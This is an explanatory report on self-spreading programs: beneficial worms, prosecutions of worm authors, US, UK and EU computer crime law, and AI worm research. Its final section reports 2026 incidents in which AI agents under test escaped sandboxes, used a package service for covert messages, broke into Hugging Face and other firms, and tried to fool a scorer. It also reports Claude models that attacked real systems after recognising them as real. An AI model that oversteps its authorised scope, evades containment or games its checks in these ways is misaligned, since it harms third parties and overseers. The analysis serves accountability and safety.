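In 2014 a researcher found an unfamiliar program on his home router that turned out to be a worm. Symantec (2015), the antivirus company, named it Linux.Wifatch and estimated that it had infected tens of thousands of routers, cameras and similar devices, probably most of them through weak passwords. Wifatch removed other malware and shut down the remote-login service it had probably used to get in. It left a message telling owners to change their passwords and update their software. On one type of video recorder it scheduled a weekly restart, perhaps because it had no better way to clear out infections there. Symantec watched the network for months and saw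 nothing malicious, but found back doors through which Wifatch's authors could have given the devices other commands. It also pointed out that Wifatch, like any other malware, infected devices without consent.

The White Team, the anonymous group that wrote Wifatch, answered Symantec in October 2015. They said they had written it to learn, for fun and for everyone's security. They published most of the source code but left out the part that infected devices, as SecurityWeek's *Developers of Mysterious Wifatch Malware Come Forward* reports.

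### The argument over beneficial worms

Supporters of beneficial worms point out that neglected machines harm other people. Criminals use open routers to attack third parties, and the owners, who may notice nothing, have little reason to fix them. Nobody can write to a hundred thousand owners, but a well-made worm could reach their devices within a day, close the hole, move on and delete itself. The White Team added that Wifatch used some of the owners' resources but saved more by stopping other malware from wasting bandwidth and electricity and from stealing passwords. Carna's author found Aidra on devices that Carna could also enter, which supports the argument that machines this exposed will probably have an intruder anyway, so the choice may be between a harmful one and a helpful one.

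The first objection is that the machines' owners didn't consent. The White Team accepted this, writing that a truly ethical project must "ask before acting" and that theirs was "only half way there". Consent matters practically as well as morally, because the owner often knows something the worm's author doesn't. The Navy, for example, knew from experience that patches sometimes break things.

Testing is harder for a worm than for an ordinary patch. A worm's author cannot try it on every kind of machine it will reach, and if it fails, the machine's owner will not know whom to call. Carna's author reduced this danger by leaving out unusual devices, which was possible because a census needs only enough machines to do the scanning. A repair worm that skipped them would leave industrial controls unprotected, and those may need protection most.

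The traffic from a repair worm's search for devices can also swamp a network, as Slammer's did, even if every repair succeeds. A worm that guards a device needs an update mechanism, which other people may seize. The White Team, which wrote Wifatch, admitted that someone could steal its signing key or find a bug that let anybody in. The team could not simply have made Wifatch delete itself, because a reset removed the worm and left the device open to infection again. The protection lasted only while Wifatch kept circulating, whereas Welchia installed a permanent patch.

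The White Team gave no figures for the savings it claimed, so nobody can say whether Wifatch did more good than harm. It is still much easier to defend than Welchia, because no one was looking after most of the devices it infected and Symantec found no damage. But good results on abandoned routers do not justify a worm that also enters networks with competent administrators, which it has no reliable way to detect.

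Some of the benefit of a repair worm can be had with the owner's permission. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an AI model to work out a separate attack for each machine. They suggest adapting it to find and patch weaknesses, and recommend that organizations use similar tools on their own systems, though this would not help routers whose owners never ask for help.

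### Who faced charges

| Case | Stated purpose | Owners' consent | Harm | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU, Philippines, 2000 | Possibly released by accident | None | Overloaded mail systems; estimates up to $10 billion | Misuse of access devices, among others | Justice Department dismissed the case |
| Welchia, 2003 | None known; code removed Blaster and patched Windows | None | Slowed networks, including Air Canada's and the Navy's | None known | Author not identified |
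| Sasser, Germany, 2004 | Not among the factors reported from the sentencing | None | Up to 18 million computers hit | Computer sabotage and data manipulation | 21 months suspended, 30 hours' service |
| MySpace worm, US, 2005 | Prank | None | Spread through members' profiles | California felony | Probation, 90 days' service, restitution, limits on computer use |
| ikee, Australia, 2009 | Curiosity, boredom, drawing attention to security | None | Repair and data costs for phone owners | None reported in 2009 | Job with an app company |
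| Carna, 2012 | Census of the internet | None; left a note on devices | Used devices' capacity; blocked some remote logins | None known | Author not identified |
| Wifatch, 2014–2015 | Learning, fun, protecting devices | None; left a message on devices | Used devices' capacity; disabled remote login | None known | Authors not identified |

Anonymity protected worm authors better than any stated purpose did. Investigators or prosecutors brought charges against three of the four people they could identify, and against none of the authors who stayed anonymous. This gives a researcher who has made a mistake a reason to keep quiet.

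Towns is the only named author against whom the authorities took no action, though his worm was about as frivolous as Kamkar's. One difference is that Kamkar's worm attacked a single company, which wanted a prosecution. Towns's victims were scattered phone owners who had altered their own phones, and Optus showed little interest in acting on their behalf. Australia and California also had different laws and prosecutors, so comparing the two cases cannot establish why the outcomes differed. With Sasser and ILOVEYOU, the scale of the damage made it unlikely that the authorities would do nothing.

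Intent to help or amuse seems to have affected the punishment more than the decision to charge, if it had any effect. Neither Kamkar nor Jaschan went to prison, and Morris received probation. But these sentences may reflect something other than motive, since all three were young and Jaschan's judge cited his age and confession.

Seven famous cases cannot show how often an escape leads to a prosecution. People remember them because the worm spread widely or because the author talked. Symantec noted that most infections of home devices go unnoticed, and the police seldom announce a decision not to pursue someone. If an experiment reaches a dozen outside machines and its author quietly cleans up, it may leave no public trace. Cases that never led to charges are therefore badly undercounted, and the true rate of prosecution is probably well below three in seven.

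### A prototype mistaken for an attack

A dangerous program can also escape a laboratory without attacking anyone. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock (ESET, 2025). Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment. PromptLock contained instructions in plain English and used an AI model to write the malicious code while it ran. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files to be scanned by many antivirus products.

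Two days later ESET learned that the program was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Md Raz, the doctoral student who led the work, told a reporter that his team had uploaded it during final testing. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that ESET had found it without knowing where it came from.

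ESET was more careful in its first report than much of the coverage was. It said that nobody had seen PromptLock in a real attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" because it got people talking about defenses, and noted that all the major antivirus products had missed the program.

Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) state in *Ransomware 3.0* that they released no usable samples and never deployed the program outside controlled test environments. The upload makes the first statement hard to accept without qualification, since a company with no connection to the team obtained both Windows and Linux versions. The program was still far from being a worm, because it could not spread between machines, and anyone using it had to get it onto a victim's computer and connect it to an AI model.

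However, someone who ran a sample out of curiosity might have lost files permanently. ESET found that its samples used the smaller of the two models that Raz and colleagues tested. With that model, the encryption code was correct in only one of the eight runs in which it worked at all. The team could have adapted its decryption tool to most of the errors, but in rare cases they could make the files unrecoverable.

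No charge or lawsuit has been reported, probably because no stranger's computer was involved. The experiment did lead to a false alarm and some wasted effort at ESET. If the file had included a note with the university's name and a contact address, like the one Carna left on routers, ESET could have asked before it published. Criminals could copy such a note, so ESET would still have had to check it with the university.

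Other teams have kept self-spreading programs on machines they control. Guan and colleagues ran their AI worm 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 machines, and on average it copied itself to about 20 of them. They left out features that would have helped it hide. Before publishing, they consulted their university and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat, and they have kept the code private. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes tests, run only on the researchers' own accounts, of worms that spread between AI agents. The researchers told the makers of the affected software before publishing and did not name the products.

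These experiments show that researchers can demonstrate a new kind of worm without entering a stranger's computer. They provide less evidence of how the worm would behave outside the test network. Guan and colleagues gave every target at least one flaw and installed no antivirus software, which made spreading easier than on a well-defended network. Their 33 machines were also too few to settle Doug McIlroy's old worry that a worm can look safe on a small network and still overwhelm a large one. Guan and colleagues write that the precautions were enough this time, but that more capable models will need further layers of containment.

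## What computer crime statutes require when a program spreads further than intended

Morris broke a provision that required intent to enter a computer but not intent to damage it. Congress has since replaced that provision with three offenses, which differ in what the defendant must have intended or risked. Under all three, and under British and European law, a researcher who releases a worm on purpose is in a very different legal position from one whose worm escapes from a laboratory by accident.

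### From one offense to three

govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* gives the current text of section 1030(a)(5), where the three offenses are, with a note on each amendment. Subparagraph (A) covers anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission" of a program or command and thereby "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer. Subparagraph (B) covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and "recklessly causes damage". Subparagraph (C) begins like (B) but ends with "causes damage and loss" and names no mental state for either. A protected computer, despite the name, need not have any security. The term includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, and so practically anything on the internet.

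| Offense | Act | Mental state for the act | Mental state for the damage | Maximum prison term, first offense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Transmitting a program or code | Knowledge | Intent | 10 years, or 1 year if none of six listed harms occurred |
| (B) | Access without authorization | Intent | Recklessness | 5 years, or 1 year if none of the six occurred |
| (C) | Access without authorization | Intent | None, but some loss must also occur | 1 year |

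Only (A) does not require access. *Prosecuting Computer Crimes*, a Justice Department manual (2015), gives the example of an attacker who floods a website with traffic but never gets in. The attacker also need not send the code directly to the victim. In *United States v. Sullivan*, a 2002 case, an employee had hidden code in a program he wrote for his employer's network. Four months later, the hidden code downloaded more code to several hundred handheld computers and made them unusable. A federal appeals court held that he had knowingly caused that transmission. By the same reasoning, a worm's author causes the transmission of later copies as well as the first.

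Insiders, who have some permission to use a machine, can violate (A) but not (B) or (C). Congress wanted insiders to be liable only for damage they intended, and outside intruders to be liable for any damage they caused. If a worm spreads out of control among computers its author is allowed to use, as one did at Xerox PARC, she does not violate (B), even if she was reckless.

In 1994, Congress rewrote the provision to focus on the transmission of harmful programs and added a lesser offense with a maximum sentence of one year. It also extended the law from "federal interest" computers to any computer used in interstate commerce. According to an earlier edition of *Prosecuting Computer Crimes*, this change accidentally excluded government and bank computers that were not used in interstate commerce. In 1996, Congress restored coverage of those computers, introduced the term "protected computer",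 and created the three offenses in nearly their present wording. A Senate committee wrote that anyone who knowingly invades a system and causes significant loss should be punished "even when the damage caused is not intentional".

Subparagraph (C) therefore keeps the Second Circuit's reading of the 1986 law, but only as a misdemeanor. Morris was convicted of a felony with a five-year maximum, whereas a first offender convicted on the same proof today would face at most one year.

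To convict Morris of a felony under (B), prosecutors would have to show that he consciously ignored a serious risk of clogging machines. His limit on the number of copies could help either side, because it shows both that he foresaw the danger and that he tried to prevent it. Cornell's commission accused him of "reckless disregard" for failing to consider the consequences, but in criminal law that failure is closer to negligence.

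The Justice Department describes (C) once as causing damage negligently and once as causing it with "no culpable mental state". The second description fits the text better, because the text covers an intruder whose program crashes a machine for a reason nobody could have foreseen.

### Damage, loss and the felony line

The statute defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. A worm that slows a machine until its owner can't work on it has impaired availability, even if it deletes no data.

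"Integrity" is harder to apply. The Justice Department considers it impaired when someone changes how a computer is instructed to operate, for instance by installing a program that records keystrokes. On that view, a worm might damage a machine just by installing itself. An author who meant it to do so would then have intended the damage, even if she thought it harmless, and would fall under (A), the most serious of the three offenses.

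That reading is probably too broad. An impairment should make something worse. If every unauthorized file counted as damage, nearly every break-in would involve damage, and Congress would have had little reason to list access and damage separately in (B) and (C). The department itself describes intrusions that cause no readily discoverable impairment. But even a narrow reading of (A) would cover some well-meant worms, such as Carna and Wifatch, which deliberately shut off remote login on strangers' devices.

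Loss is "any reasonable cost to any victim". It includes the wages of staff who investigate and repair, and revenue lost while a service is down. It excludes the cost of helping the police and of new security measures unrelated to the intrusion. There can be loss without damage. In one of the Justice Department's examples, a community college spends about $7,500 of staff time checking its systems after a break-in and finds nothing altered. The intruder has not committed (C), which requires damage regardless of the size of the loss. A few courts in civil cases have treated the copying of private data as damage in itself, but the department knew of no criminal case in which a court had done so and advised prosecutors to be cautious.

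An offense under (A) or (B) becomes a felony if it causes any one of six harms:

- losses of at least $5,000 within a year
- damage to ten or more protected computers within a year
- an actual or potential effect on someone's medical care
- physical injury
- a threat to public health or safety
- damage to a computer that the US government uses for justice, national defense or national security

Before 2008, damage that caused none of the listed harms was not an offense under this provision. That year, Congress made it a misdemeanor and added the ten-computer rule. Congress had already settled in 2001 that prosecutors may add up losses across victims, so a worm that costs 5,000 owners a dollar each meets the $5,000 threshold.

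These thresholds hardly matter for worms. A worm that starts on one machine and doubles steadily passes ten machines at its fourth doubling, and if it impairs each machine it enters, prosecutors do not need to calculate financial losses. They also do not need to prove that the defendant intended the listed harm. In another of the department's examples, a departing hospital administrator leaves behind a program that deletes the passwords of the doctors and nurses in a maternity unit. A colleague restores them in ten minutes, and no patients are there at the time, but the potential effect on care is enough to qualify as a listed harm. Liability for remote consequences may still be limited, because one appeals court approved a jury instruction that losses must be a "natural and foreseeable result" of the damage. The department suggests that prosecutors prove this where they can.

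Later convictions raise the maximum to 20 years under (A) or (B) and 10 years under (C). A defendant who violates (A) and knowingly or recklessly causes a death can go to prison for life.

### Permission after *Van Buren*

A researcher whose experiment damages nothing can still violate another part of the statute. Section 1030(a)(2) covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization, or "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information from it. The maximum sentence is ordinarily one year in prison. Carna's census of the internet would be a natural case to charge under this section, since its whole purpose was to collect information.

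The Supreme Court interpreted this provision in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. A Georgia police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in his department's records (ABA Journal, *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*). He was entitled to use the system, but not for that purpose. The Court held, six to three, that a person exceeds authorized access only by obtaining information from areas of a computer that are off-limits to him, such as particular files or folders (SCOTUSblog, *Van Buren v. United States*). Justice Amy Coney Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" (Project DISCO, *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*), meaning that a person either can or cannot get into a system, or into a given area within it.

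The officer's bad motive therefore didn't turn permitted access into a crime. In 1997, an appeals court threw out the fraud conviction of an IRS employee who had looked up acquaintances' tax returns, because satisfying "idle curiosity" was not obtaining anything of value. The Justice Department later wrote that prosecutors could charge such conduct under section 1030(a)(2). That charge looks doubtful after *Van Buren* because the employee's password gave him access to the records.

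By the same logic, if a bad purpose does not make permitted access unauthorized, a good purpose should not substitute for permission, and a worm's author usually has no permission from anyone whose machine it enters. *Van Buren* also does not narrow subparagraphs (B) and (C), which never used the phrase "exceeds authorized access".

The decision leaves some doubt about what counts as a gate. An analysis in Lawfare points to a footnote suggesting that the test might depend on authentication, meaning checking a user's identity with a password or something similar. On that view, a worm that guesses passwords gets through a closed gate, and one that uses a software flaw to bypass the login most likely does too. A device with an empty password is a harder case. The Second Circuit's test in *Morris*, whether the defendant had used a program for its intended function, would still count against an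 intruder there, but another appeals court found a similar test, based on an owner's reasonable expectations, too vague.

### What the defendant has to know

Since 2022 federal prosecutors have also had to follow a Justice Department charging policy titled *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*. In any case about access without authorization, they must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, when he acted, "the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized". Their evidence can be a security measure, even a weak one that failed, a clear message telling him to keep out, or his own words and behavior. They would be interested in behavior like Morris's attempts to hide where his worm came from.

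Prosecutors must prove that a researcher knew the facts that made her worm's access unauthorized, but not that she knew the access was illegal. If she knows that no owner has agreed to the worm, believing that the law permits research is no defense. But if she sincerely believes that every machine the worm can reach belongs to her lab, she lacks the required knowledge, even if the worm then gets into a stranger's computer.

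The policy gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, and the department can change it. Its rule on access without authorization does not list (A), which requires no access. But the knowledge requirement also has support in the statute, because it fits the word "intentionally" in (B) and (C), which Congress chose in 1986 to keep careless access out of the criminal law. The policy also tells prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research, a separate protection with its own conditions. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawyers now disagree over how the knowledge requirement applies when an AI agent breaks in.

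### The British offenses

Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offense to cause "a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access" to a program or data on any computer, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The offense requires neither damage nor successful access. According to *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, the computer performing the function can be the defendant's own. Someone who intends her worm to enter strangers' machines therefore commits the offense when she starts it on her own computer. In the United States, a worm that never left that computer would be an attempt at most. Under section 1, it is also no defense that the worm selected its targets automatically, because the intent "need not be directed at" any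 particular computer.

Section 3 of the UK Computer Misuse Act covers impairment and carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The defendant must do an unauthorized act in relation to a computer, knowing that it is unauthorized, and must either intend to impair a computer's operation or block access to its contents, or be reckless about doing so. A temporary slowdown counts as impairment. The offense is roughly equivalent to 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5)(B) in the United States, but the maximum sentence is twice as long and prosecutors don't have to prove a harm from a statutory list.

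In 2015, Parliament added section 3ZA to the Computer Misuse Act. It covers unauthorized acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Damage to human welfare includes disrupting transport, communications, health services or the supply of money, so a worm like Slammer, which disrupted flights and cash machines, might qualify. The defendant must know that the act is unauthorized but need only be reckless about the damage. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act caused or seriously risked death, illness, injury or harm to national security.

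Recklessness about the harm can therefore be enough under sections 3 and 3ZA, but sections 1, 3 and 3ZA all require the person to have known that they had no permission. The guidance is clearest on section 1, for which "mere recklessness is not sufficient".

A researcher who never releases a worm can still commit an offense by giving it to others. Section 3A covers anyone who supplies a program believing, not merely suspecting, that others are likely to use it for one of these crimes. Under the guidance, prosecutors should ask whether the supplier sent the program to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. This is a good reason to keep such code private, as Guan and colleagues did with their AI worm.

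A harmless purpose is no defense to these offenses, but it may shorten a sentence. In 2012 the Court of Appeal reviewed the case of Glen Mangham, who had got into Facebook's computers and changed how some of its programs worked, and Facebook had spent $200,000 responding. The court listed planning, damage, privacy and the cost of repair among the sentencing factors, and held that motive and benefit were also relevant.

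### The EU directive and the Budapest Convention

*Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires EU countries to criminalize certain attacks on computers. Article 4 covers system interference, which means "seriously hindering or interrupting the functioning of an information system" by transmitting, deleting or altering data, among other methods, and another article covers illegal access. Both apply to conduct that is intentional and "without right", at least in cases that are not minor. According to a European Parliament summary, an act is without right if the owner or another right holder has not authorized it, or if national law does not permit it.

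The directive does not mention recklessness in these offenses. A researcher who releases a worm hoping that it will do no harm intends the access but not the serious hindrance, so Article 4 does not require any country to punish her for the hindrance. However, the directive only sets minimum rules and national parliaments can go further, so a researcher's liability in France or Poland depends on that country's code.

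The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, served as a model for the directive. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, the directive follows the convention's definition of computer data and defines an information system similarly. The convention's offenses of illegal access and system interference also require that the act be intentional and without right. A country can therefore comply with both the convention and the directive without making it a crime to let a program escape through carelessness.

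### When a worm crosses borders

A worm that picks addresses at random can infect computers in any country. Its author can't choose which countries' laws will apply, and usually several do. Suppose a researcher in London releases a worm that infects computers in Ohio and Lyon. British courts have jurisdiction because she was in the country when she acted, even if the worm infected nothing there. The Ohio computer is a protected computer under American law. EU countries must establish jurisdiction over offenses committed even partly on their territory, so France can prosecute as well.

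Since 2001, the American law has covered computers abroad if their use affects US commerce or communications. The older definition did not clearly cover an American who attacked a foreign system, or a foreigner who went through American networks to get from one country to another. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* requires a "significant link" with the UK, such as the defendant or the computer being there. The Crown Prosecution Service suggests that traffic through a server in England or Wales could be enough, which would bring in many worms.

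Britain can also prosecute its citizens for acts abroad that were crimes in the country where they took place, and the directive has a similar rule. The British rule would not have covered a British author working in the Philippines in May 2000, because the Philippines had no computer crime law then, but Britain could still have prosecuted if the program had reached machines in Britain.

Countries with overlapping jurisdiction won't necessarily all bring a case. American prosecutors, for instance, must consider whether another jurisdiction is likely to deal with the crime effectively. Even so, a researcher needs to check more than her own country's law.

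### One worm, three versions

Suppose the London researcher's worm enters computers through a software flaw, installs a copy of itself and does nothing else. It reaches 200 outside machines, slows them for a day and costs each owner $40 to remove. The $8,000 total exceeds the American threshold for losses, and the 200 damaged machines exceed the threshold of ten. No hospital or government computer is among them. This example assumes that each country has jurisdiction.

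In the first version, the researcher releases the worm on purpose and expects it to spread without bothering anyone. In the second, she runs it on a laboratory network she believes is closed, but she forgot to turn off one laptop's wireless connection. In the third, a colleague has told her in writing that the laptop still sometimes goes online. She reads the message, decides the risk is worth taking and starts the worm.

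| Provision | Released to spread harmlessly | Leaked through carelessness | Leaked after a known warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (a)(5)(A) | Only if installing a copy counts as intended damage | No: she intended no damage to outside machines | Probably not: accepting a risk is not intending the result |
| US (a)(5)(B) | Yes, a felony, if she knew the worm might slow machines and ignored the risk | No: she did not intend the access | Probably not: the damage may be reckless, but the access must be intentional |
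| US (a)(5)(C) | Yes, a misdemeanor | No: same reason | Probably not: same reason |
| US charging policy on knowledge | Met: she knew that no owner had agreed | Not met | Doubtful: she knew of a possible route out, not that the worm would take it |
| UK section 1 | Yes | No: she intended access only to the lab's machines | Probably not: recklessness about permission is not enough |
| UK section 3 | Yes, if she was reckless about slowing machines | No: she did not know of any unauthorized act | Probably not, unless she was practically certain of the leak |
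| UK section 3ZA | No: a day's slowdown on 200 machines is not serious damage | No | No |
| EU illegal access | Yes, unless the case is minor | No | Not required, though national law may go further |
| EU system interference | Probably not: she intended no serious hindrance | No | Not required, though national law may go further |
| Budapest Convention | Illegal access, but probably not system interference | No | Not required |

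The second version fits none of the offenses, although the owners suffer as much as in the first. Under both American and British law, recklessness about harm can be enough, but only if the person knowingly or intentionally entered a computer or acted on it without permission. The careless researcher does not meet that condition because she did not know that her worm would do so.

Subparagraph (A) does not cover the escape either, although it requires no access. The researcher knowingly transmitted the program from one lab machine to another. If she designed it to crash its targets, she also intended damage, and a prosecutor might argue that this intent is enough because the outside owners had authorized nothing. That argument would revive the dispute in *Morris* over how much of the statute the word "intentionally" applies to. The more natural reading is that she intended to damage only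 the lab's own machines, which she was entitled to do.

The warned researcher is a much closer case, and much depends on the wording of the warning. From a message that the laptop sometimes goes online, she learns only of a risk. If the message had said that the laptop was online at that moment and that the worm would reach it within seconds, she would have been practically certain of the result, which normally counts as knowledge. Section 3 of the British act would then probably apply, because it requires knowledge of the unauthorized act and recklessness about the harm, but doesn't require that she wanted to get into anyone's computer. The American offenses would remain uncertain, since (B) and (C) require intentional access and the Second Circuit never had to decide whether certainty is enough. Courts also sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as knowing it, so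 leaving the colleague's message unopened would be a poor defense.

Criminal law has good reason to exclude careless spreading, because a broad offense could make criminals of people who unknowingly pass on a worm from an infected laptop. That reason does not apply to a specialist who builds a self-spreading program, reads a warning about a hole in its containment and runs it anyway. She may well put more people at risk than someone who deliberately releases a slow, well-tested worm, yet only the person who meant to release a worm has clearly committed a crime. A legislature could close this gap without affecting ordinary users by limiting a new offense to people who knowingly run a self-spreading program and consciously ignore a serious risk that it will escape.

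A researcher who commits no crime when her worm escapes may still commit one after she finds out. Merely failing to act is hard to describe as accessing a computer or transmitting a program. But if she leaves a server running that sends the copies new instructions, each instruction is a new transmission, and she now knows where it is going. She might keep the copies running to collect data, for instance, as the Carna botnet's operator did for months.

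Even if a researcher only sends a command to delete the escaped worm, she accesses computers without their owners' consent. Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, that could be her first clear offense, because this time she knows the access is unauthorized. A prosecution for cleaning up seems very unlikely, and under the American damage provisions there might be no damage to charge. She can avoid the problem by programming the worm, before the experiment begins, to delete itself at a set time.

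## AI tests that reached other organizations' systems in 2026

In 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute attacked systems unrelated to their tests. Nobody at these organizations had asked for the attacks, but the cases differ in ways that matter for liability. Staff had made different choices about internet access and instructions, and some had seen signs of trouble beforehand.

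### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI's models were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can develop a working attack on a piece of software. Two accounts of the incident came out on August 26. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), one was a 37-page report by OpenAI and the other a 91-page analysis by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

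OpenAI says it runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could get software packages through an internal service that fetched them from outside.

Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with its normal safeguards. Every agent was instructed to attack its target through one specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the METR and Redwood analysis).

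ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the targets could not be broken in the intended way, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. By assigning such tasks to very persistent agents, OpenAI had unintentionally given them a reason to look for other ways to complete them.

### The warnings before July

Agents had been getting around their limits since the spring. On May 8, during training, an agent that needed files from the internet tried to reach them through the package service and failed. By May 13, agents were using the service as a message board, leaving one another notes. On May 26, some got through to the internet. Others, which had limited web access, created pages on the site of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using login tokens that its customers had accidentally exposed. Around that time, a team at OpenAI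 noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

Agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package service on June 26. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the scanning to the test and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

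The activity continued for another week, until it brought the service down late on July 4. Investigators then discovered the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the vulnerabilities they had found and told the service's maker about the flaw. OpenAI let the tests resume on July 7. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC that day, and by 00:06 the next day agents had reached a public website.

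OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But the staff who handled the June 27 alert and the team that had seen the board in May did know about it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

In the company's favor, the alerts of June 27 and July 5 concerned its own network, and it paused and made repairs before restarting. Its account doesn't suggest that anyone foresaw an attack on another company. But one team had already seen agents on the internet, so the company would find it harder to argue that nobody had reason to doubt the sandbox.

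Nearly all of this history comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues focused on July 7 to 13, and their agreement with the company excluded the adequacy of its safeguards and its handling of the incident. There is no independent account of why staff let the test continue on June 27.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new runs and meant to isolate them from one another. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 of them found a new message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

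OpenAI says the agents behind the attack were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks, while the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think that most wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret text that counted as an answer, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI used no such check. If so, the agents attacked another company largely to get around a check that did not exist, and they could have passed by submitting the text.

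The agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet on July 10 and got into the company's production servers the next day. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By July 13 they had run code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account, and placed some private material in public repositories. One agent changed a private source repository and proposed that Hugging Face adopt the change, but it never reached released software.

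Agents also stored files in an account belonging to a customer of an unnamed company and broke into an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had put online. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognized in their written reasoning that they were going beyond the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Recognizing this rarely stopped them. One agent did refuse to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to e-mail the owner of a private dataset, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. In three to six cases an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

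This reasoning is weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew, because the company had mostly monitored its coding agents rather than research tests like this one. OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found in preliminary experiments that its normal product instructions and software cut such break-ins to less than one percent of the earlier rate. Using them in research tests may therefore be a simple precaution, though OpenAI designed and ran these experiments itself after the breach.

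The independent review has limits. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days without payment, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they say the report notes any important removal. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Agents running that model had joined the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. Their counts are more reliable than their interpretations of motive, because they could trace a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them.

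### Who noticed first

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. Wijk and colleagues date Hugging Face's response to July 13, when it locked out the remaining agents. By OpenAI's own chronology, Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI writes that it "detected the unexpected model behavior and investigated", starting from an alert on July 19.

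OpenAI linked the incident to its own models on July 20, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the company replied that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, so it might also have identified the source.

### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs. All three involved test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside company that helps run such tests. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the internet connection was open.

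Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate probably underestimates how often a model with an open connection attacks other organizations' systems, since many of the runs may have been properly isolated.

Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. The models ran without the usual filters and monitoring but still had their safety training. Each of the three reacted differently to signs that its target was real.

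Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest model, had to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real website. It had trouble reaching the fictional company, so in four runs it attacked the real one, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognized in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. In two of them it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

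Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public library of Python software, expecting a fictional company to install it. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the setting was staged, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026, which was correct. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the program. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen there to get further into the company's systems.

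The third model, an unreleased research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine had no connection to the challenge, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is a fair description of the research model, which had false information and stopped once it identified the error, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after identifying a system as real. The false information came from Anthropic, which accepts that checking the connections and watching the tests live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also accepts that Claude probably would not have gone online if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were off limits.

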